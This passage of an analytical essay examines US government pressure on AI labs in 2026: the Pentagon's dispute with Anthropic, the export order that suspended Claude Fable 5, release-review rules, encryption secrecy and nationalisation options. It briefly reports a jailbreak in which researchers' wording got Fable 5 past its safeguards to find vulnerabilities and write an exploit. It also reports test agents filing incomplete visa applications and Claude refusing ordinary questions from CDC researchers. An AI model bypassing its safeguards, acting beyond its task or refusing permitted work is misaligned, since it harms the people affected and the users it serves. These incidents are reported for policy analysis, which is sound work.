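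As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. If accurate, this is probably the strongest fact in the government's favour, because commanders can't wait for a company's permission during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He argued that because AI models are so opaque, the Pentagon could not rule out hidden biases in a model from a company it distrusted.

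In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those limits are much broader than the two in the court record, which shows that Anthropic had offered to drop most of its other restrictions.

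Anthropic's case rests mainly on reliability. Amodei told Michael that the company set the limits because it knows how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In Anthropic's view, Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

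The reliability argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where a model's maker has good reason to know its weaknesses. It would no longer hold if the models became good enough, and the Pentagon could reply that it runs its own tests. The argument about outdated surveillance law is more political. If the law has fallen behind, Congress should fix it, though that doesn't help anyone under surveillance in the meantime.

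Still, a company can decline a sale without winning either argument. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it leave. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to forbid private companies to deal with Anthropic.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked to The Information.

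OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These look like Anthropic's two prohibitions with a third added. If they bind the Pentagon in the same way, Hegseth accepted terms from OpenAI that he had punished Anthropic for insisting on. If they only restate existing law, OpenAI gave way on the point that Anthropic would not concede. OpenAI's summary does not show which is true, because that depends on the contracts' exact wording and who gets to interpret it.

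OpenAI also takes a more modest view of its own role, saying that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". It supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Hegseth's January order applies to every supplier, so Google and Elon Musk's xAI would also have to accept the "any lawful use" clause in any new contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

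### The court rulings

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California over Section 3252 and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over FASCSA. By then, the blacklisting had led more than 100 corporate customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company expected the full measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that they were probably unlawful and were doing Anthropic irreparable harm. Her August order made this final. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memo helped prove this, because he had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

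She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by penalising it before it could answer the accusations. A hearing could have corrected a basic mistake about Anthropic's control over its models. Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once it has been delivered to the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other company's opaque model, which left its lack of "trust" in Anthropic as its only remaining argument. Finally, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires.

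The D.C. Circuit was far more deferential. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive, so the danger of Claude failing or refusing at a critical moment was enough. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that FASCSA, like Section 3252, requires malicious intent.

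The majority relied on two incidents that look less serious in Lin's order. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin writes that the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that it was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, Anthropic supposedly objected to a military operation. Lin describes a comment by an unnamed executive to a contractor, and notes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object.

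The contract is a better ground for the ruling than the opacity of AI. A supplier that reserves the right to say no is less dependable than one that does not, and a court that defers to the government on national security can accept that as a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the same is true of OpenAI's models, so opacity does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

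The two courts applied different laws, so they could both be right about what a supply-chain risk is, but they disagree about the government's motive. On much the same evidence, Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that they were reacting to its refusal to accept a contract term. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic proper notice as harmless error.

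National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the court's reading may turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one that can be used against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. If the reading stands, the Pentagon will be able to penalise a lab for its terms without buying a share in the lab or testing the limits of the Defense Production Act.

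### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, filed a supporting brief. They wrote that Hegseth had announced his conclusion and supplied the reasons later, and that the ruling would discourage labs from setting safeguards at all, as reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

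The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

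For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. According to Mondaq, defence contractors have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said in his November interview that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

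Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed with Amodei how they might use Mythos, the company's model for finding software vulnerabilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic also signed the administration's AI accord. On 19 November, the company went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and the next day Michael called it a supply-chain risk on television. The blacklisting has not ruined Anthropic, but Lin's injunction has blocked the broadest measures against it since March.

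## Government control over the release, export and publication of AI models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how one customer could use Claude. That same year, other parts of the US government began to influence when labs release models, who may use them, and what labs publish about the models' discoveries. Under these controls, the labs keep their owners, managers and profits.

Concern about hacking was the main reason for these controls. Officials want to examine models that are good at finding software flaws before attackers can use them, and to give defenders a head start.

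### Review before release

President Trump signed the voluntary review order on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

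The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials can also help the developer choose those partners.

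The 30 days therefore end with a limited release, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model to themselves. PBS News, however, described the 30 days as the month before public release.

Participation is voluntary. The order contains no penalty for a company that refuses, and Section 3(c) rules out using the review process to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. The tests cover only hacking, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger a review.

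Lawyers still expected the order to change how labs work. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the classified tests and the review window "significant institutional architecture". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30-day window in their release schedules, and said the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Most labs will probably take part, because a lab that refused a review would struggle to defend that choice if its model later caused serious harm.

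The administration kept the finished framework confidential. On 9 September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release it. A detailed list of what makes a model dangerous could help attackers, which is a good reason to classify the tests themselves. The reason for withholding what the labs have agreed to do is less clear.

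### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company promised four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes making sure that they do not hack into other systems.
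2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Trump called the principles "morally binding", but nobody can sue to enforce them. The nearest thing to a legal sanction is probably consumer-protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead the public about what they do. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and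 Industry Leaders* (2026).

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The definition could matter more than the name, which is mostly branding, because it might determine which companies have to comply with a later law.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, and its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. The Force's job is to coordinate and advise, but several members have their own powers in the agencies they run.

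On 17 October, Clayton said the Force was considering a rule that would require labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems. As a reason, he cited a case in which AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August (MeriTalk, 2026). Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and to prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. A duty to report such incidents would be fairly ordinary regulation, and it would bind companies in a way that neither the June order nor the Accord does.

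### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued a binding order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

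At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on short notice, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

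The letter did not explain the danger in detail. The fullest explanation is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the exploit. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot AI.

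If those results are right, anything dangerous that the order withheld was already available elsewhere, including in China. But the results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the order instead to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Both accounts could be true. A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a trick that an American hacker could use just as easily, but banning every foreigner is a very broad response to one Chinese group.

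Officials may have tried persuasion first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

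Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and significant compute for government research. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban on Fable after the company agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

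Another order remained possible, because Lutnick had reserved the right in his letter of 26 June to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Bove notes that Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again.

OpenAI restricted a release at the government's request, without a binding order. On the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It called the limited release a "short-term step" towards a wider one. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier must have made the request harder to refuse.

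### The legal basis and what it means for foreign users

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

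The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

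Lawyers at Mayer Brown considered both the letter's target and its scope new. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify one.

It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends Claude a question, only the answer goes to Canada, and the weights stay on the server. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access, and this suggests the bill's sponsors doubt that the department already has that power.

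Finally, the rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner everywhere. Mayer Brown did accept that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

No court has decided whether the order was legal. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, which gives officials a practical precedent for trying it again.

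Foreign users can therefore lose access to an American model overnight, even in an allied country, on evidence they will never see. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of their AI users. If labs build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept their access. That would make the order easier for Washington to impose, and perhaps more tempting. Some foreign companies may instead turn to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off.

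The ban on foreign staff could damage a lab just as much if it lasted, because many leading researchers at American labs are not US citizens and would be unable to work on their employer's best model.

The June executive order did not prevent Lutnick from acting, even though it disclaims mandatory licensing. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under the voluntary review process, and Section 5 preserves every department's existing legal powers.

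### Secrecy over what models discover

On 2 December 2026, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Cryptography protects messages, payments and state secrets with mathematical problems that should be too hard to solve without the key. The NSA called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods that should withstand even quantum computers.

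In a second, calmer statement that day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* also reports that an unnamed US official would not say which companies had made the disclosures.

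Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

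Neither company said that the government had ordered it to keep anything secret, and neither cited a law that would allow such an order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, imposed secrecy. On the public record, the labs kept quiet about their methods by agreement, and they had good reason to do so whatever officials wanted.

The day after the joint statement, Axios published a far more dramatic account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, citing no named sources. VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. He also writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased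 models, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeats the report but notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it, so VandeHei is still the only source. Parts of the report are consistent with public information. The government and the companies have confirmed that the labs made discoveries and discussed them with officials, and the June order gave the NSA a formal role in assessing new models. No one has publicly confirmed the request to pause or that any model was rejected.

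"Rejected or pulled back" is also vague. It might refer to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which the public already knew about. If VandeHei means models the public has never heard of, the United States has a licensing system in practice, even though Trump's June order says it does not authorise one.

There are arguments for and against a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worry that Chinese spies would take the results and complete the work.

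The case for a pause depends mostly on how quickly the world can upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will probably take longer. A stolen method would be very valuable until they finish, which is a reasonable argument for delaying the last steps towards a working attack. There is much less reason to stop looking for weaknesses, because people have to know which systems are vulnerable to replace them.

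Secrecy can also lead to further state control. A lab that knows how to break common encryption holds a secret that an intelligence service would normally keep to itself. This gives officials a reason to vet the lab's staff and supervise its security. Aschenbrenner expected the government's involvement to deepen in this way.

### Soft nationalisation or product regulation

Governments routinely require companies to test medicines and aircraft before selling them, and order unsafe ones off the market. Few people would call that nationalisation. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe AI releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and set out in law. The controls of 2026 mostly dealt with dangers to outsiders, which is the normal purpose of product regulation. The government did not use them to take shares in the labs or appoint their managers.

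Officials used these controls in a less normal way. A drug company can read the rules in advance, knows that they apply to its competitors, and can challenge a decision. Lutnick acted against one company, Anthropic, by private letter, gave few reasons, and reversed himself after two weeks of talks. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI weakens that suspicion, although only Anthropic received a binding order.

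A bill by Representative Lori Trahan shows what more conventional regulation might look like. The July draft, described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would require large developers to register with the government, publish and follow their safety rules, undergo an independent audit every year, and publish a redacted version of the result. Its written requirements would be more burdensome than the voluntary system's, but a lab would know what it had to do. An informal system gives officials more discretion, since a company that depends on their goodwill may agree to things no law requires. Anthropic's promise of staff and compute for government research is an example.

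Officials' influence over the choice of customers is closer to soft nationalisation. Governments often decide which foreigners may buy a sensitive product, but in June 2026 American officials also decided which American companies could use Mythos 5, something Anthropic's management would normally decide. However, this lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic still set its own prices and kept its revenue.

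The confirmed measures look more like improvised regulation of a dangerous product than soft nationalisation. The reported request to pause cryptographic work would be more intrusive than any of them, because officials would be trying to decide what a private lab may investigate, before any product existed.

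## State ownership and outright takeover in the United States and China

In the same months of 2026, politicians in Washington began to discuss whether the public should own part of the labs, mainly so it could share in the profits. The proposals ranged from a gift of 5% of OpenAI to a tax that would take half of every large AI company.

### Federal stakes in AI companies

By mid-2026, OpenAI and the Trump administration had been discussing a government stake in the company for more than a year, according to a CNBC report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The Financial Times reported in July that Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaska residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Tom's Hardware calculates that OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. According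 to Quartz (2026), it was unclear whether Google, Meta or Anthropic would join, and the plan might need an act of Congress. The reports rely on unnamed people, who described the talks as being at an early stage.

The plan would give Washington little formal control unless its shares came with special rights, because other shareholders could outvote a 5% stake. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on the board. At U.S. Steel, it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI lab would give the government more control than 5% of the ordinary stock.

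When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" and pointed to Intel as a model, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. By early December, the administration had announced no stake in either company. Anthropic promised in October to give 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", plus up to 2% more each time the company's value grows by half (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). The fund belongs to Anthropic, so the government gets no shares or votes.

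The administration can influence a company without owning any of it. In November, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct, and reinstated him less than two weeks later. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls the White House instrumental in his return. The government held no Nvidia shares at the time. Trump said afterwards that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about accusations of insider trading.

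Public ownership could even weaken the government's control of AI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. When the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic's owners bore the cost, and officials might have hesitated if the Treasury had been one of them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would put the shares in a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights, and keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Two explanations for public ownership have little to do with preventing dangerous uses of AI. Kalash suggests that companies may accept a small public stake as "political insurance" against harsher regulation, while Techdirt's *The Party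 That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) argues that Trump is demanding a cut of the companies in return for not attacking them.

### Sanders's plan for half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders wants public control of AI companies. The bill he introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The stock would go into a public fund, which his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, enough at first for more than $1,000 per person.

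Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With half the votes, they could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and they could pass their own proposals with a little support from other shareholders. But managers and the board usually decide whether to release a model without a shareholder vote, so board seats are important. Sanders promised the public equal representation on each board in his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but the official summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, mentions only voting shares.

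Google and Meta would have 90 days to split off their AI businesses. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the separated companies could not share directors or officers, own shares in each other or lend each other money. Ninety days seems very short for such a split, since Google runs its AI and search engine in the same data centres.

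Leddy also reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who says Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take property from private shareholders. Sanders answers that AI companies trained their models on books, songs and conversations that humanity as a whole produced. That is a reasonable argument for giving the public something, but it does not explain why the share should be half.

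CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the old Congress ends in early January, and Trump could veto a new bill. DeHaven expects the new majority to investigate the stakes the government already owns. Congress did not approve those purchases, and Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority behind many of the deals untested.

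### What a takeover would need in US law

The main legal limit on a president seizing an AI lab outright comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that being commander-in-chief did not give him that power.

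Courts today rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman's power was at its weakest because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

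Whether the president could take over an AI lab would therefore depend on which laws the president could cite. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers told the Court that the procedures for using it were too slow for the crisis, and Congress let most of that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 military draft law, still in force, lets the president take over a "plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The president could try to use it against a lab that refused such an order, but it is unclear whether a model counts as one of the "articles or materials" the law covers. Declaring a national emergency would not be enough, because a declaration only activates emergency powers that Congress has granted in other laws.

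The safest route to nationalisation is a new act of Congress. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and sensibly treats that language as contingency planning. Congress can act fast when it is frightened. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier lab engineer, assumes that a sufficiently motivated government will find a legal way.

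*Youngstown* would also protect a lab less well than it protected the steel companies. Truman held the mills for less than eight weeks before returning them. In that time, officials could copy a lab's model weights and much of its code. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but would struggle to check that they had.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property, so a government that took only the algorithmic secrets would probably still have to pay. Buying Anthropic alone would cost almost $2 trillion, more than a quarter of annual federal spending. The owners can't stop a lawful taking by objecting to the price, though, and the government can pay later. Sanders's bill might avoid the need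 for compensation by being a tax, but shareholders would certainly argue in court that the tax is really a taking.

### The railways and radio in the First World War

The cheaper course is to take temporary control and pay rent. President Wilson did this with the railways:

1. Congress gave him the authority in advance. A clause in the Army's budget law of August 1916 let the president take over transport systems in wartime.
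2. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and by December freight had jammed the eastern lines. Wilson issued a proclamation on 26 December and took control two days later.
3. The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the network as a single system. The companies kept their property, and most of the staff stayed.
4. In March 1918, Congress set the rent at each railway's average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the peace.
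5. The companies got them back on 1 March 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion.

The legal steps would suit an AI lab well, but the rent formula, which averages income from past years, would not. Railways had steady incomes, while Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 47-fold between early 2025 and May 2026, according to Lichtenberg. An average would pay its owners a tiny fraction of what they were giving up. OpenAI has been losing money, so the formula would give its owners nothing. Congress would have to base the rent on estimates of future profits, which are disputed.

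Radio is a closer match for AI, as it was a young technology with obvious military uses. The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close private stations in wartime or hand them to a government department. In April 1917, Wilson gave the Navy control of the commercial stations it wanted, and amateurs had to shut down. After the armistice, the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make the Navy's monopoly permanent, but Congress refused. The government instead achieved its aim of keeping radio out of foreign hands through a private company. With the Navy's encouragement, General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919, and RCA bought out the British-controlled company that had dominated American radio.

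In both cases, Congress had passed the law before the emergency, the country was formally at war, and the owners got their businesses back. A president who feared losing an AI race in peacetime would lack the first two conditions, and a government that believed Aschenbrenner's argument would probably not want to return the labs.

### What a lab is worth if its staff leave

AI researchers can take their skills to a rival more easily than railwaymen could in 1918, at least while other private labs exist. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California, where most of the labs are, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor.

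jhallard thinks a coerced lab would fall behind even if few people resigned. In an invented scenario, the government first gets an existing model, which is no longer at the frontier within three months. It then compels the lab to remove the model's refusals. The engineers comply, but they stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors begin to worry about political risk, the lab can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for seats on the board. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

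The argument rests on how much of the knowledge is held by a few people. jhallard says that luck and judgement decide many training runs, and that a handful of specialists can make the difference between leading and trailing. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but had not regained a place among the leaders when jhallard was writing in early 2026. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and chose their employer partly for its mission, so a pay rise might not keep them.

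The Pentagon has since publicly threatened and blacklisted Anthropic, but investors still put $65 billion into the company and then bought its shares at a record price. This counts against the financial half of the spiral. The episode is weaker evidence about how staff would react, because Anthropic was resisting the government and its researchers had a cause to rally around. They might react very differently if the government were in charge.

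There are also good reasons to think a seized lab would keep much of its value:

- jhallard's scenario has one lab under pressure while its competitors stay free. If the government took over all the leading labs at once, researchers who resigned would have far fewer places to go.
- Some would stay out of patriotism, or because they thought the danger was real, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project did.
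- A government that mainly wanted to keep the technology from China, or to use a model it already had, would not need the lab to stay at the frontier.
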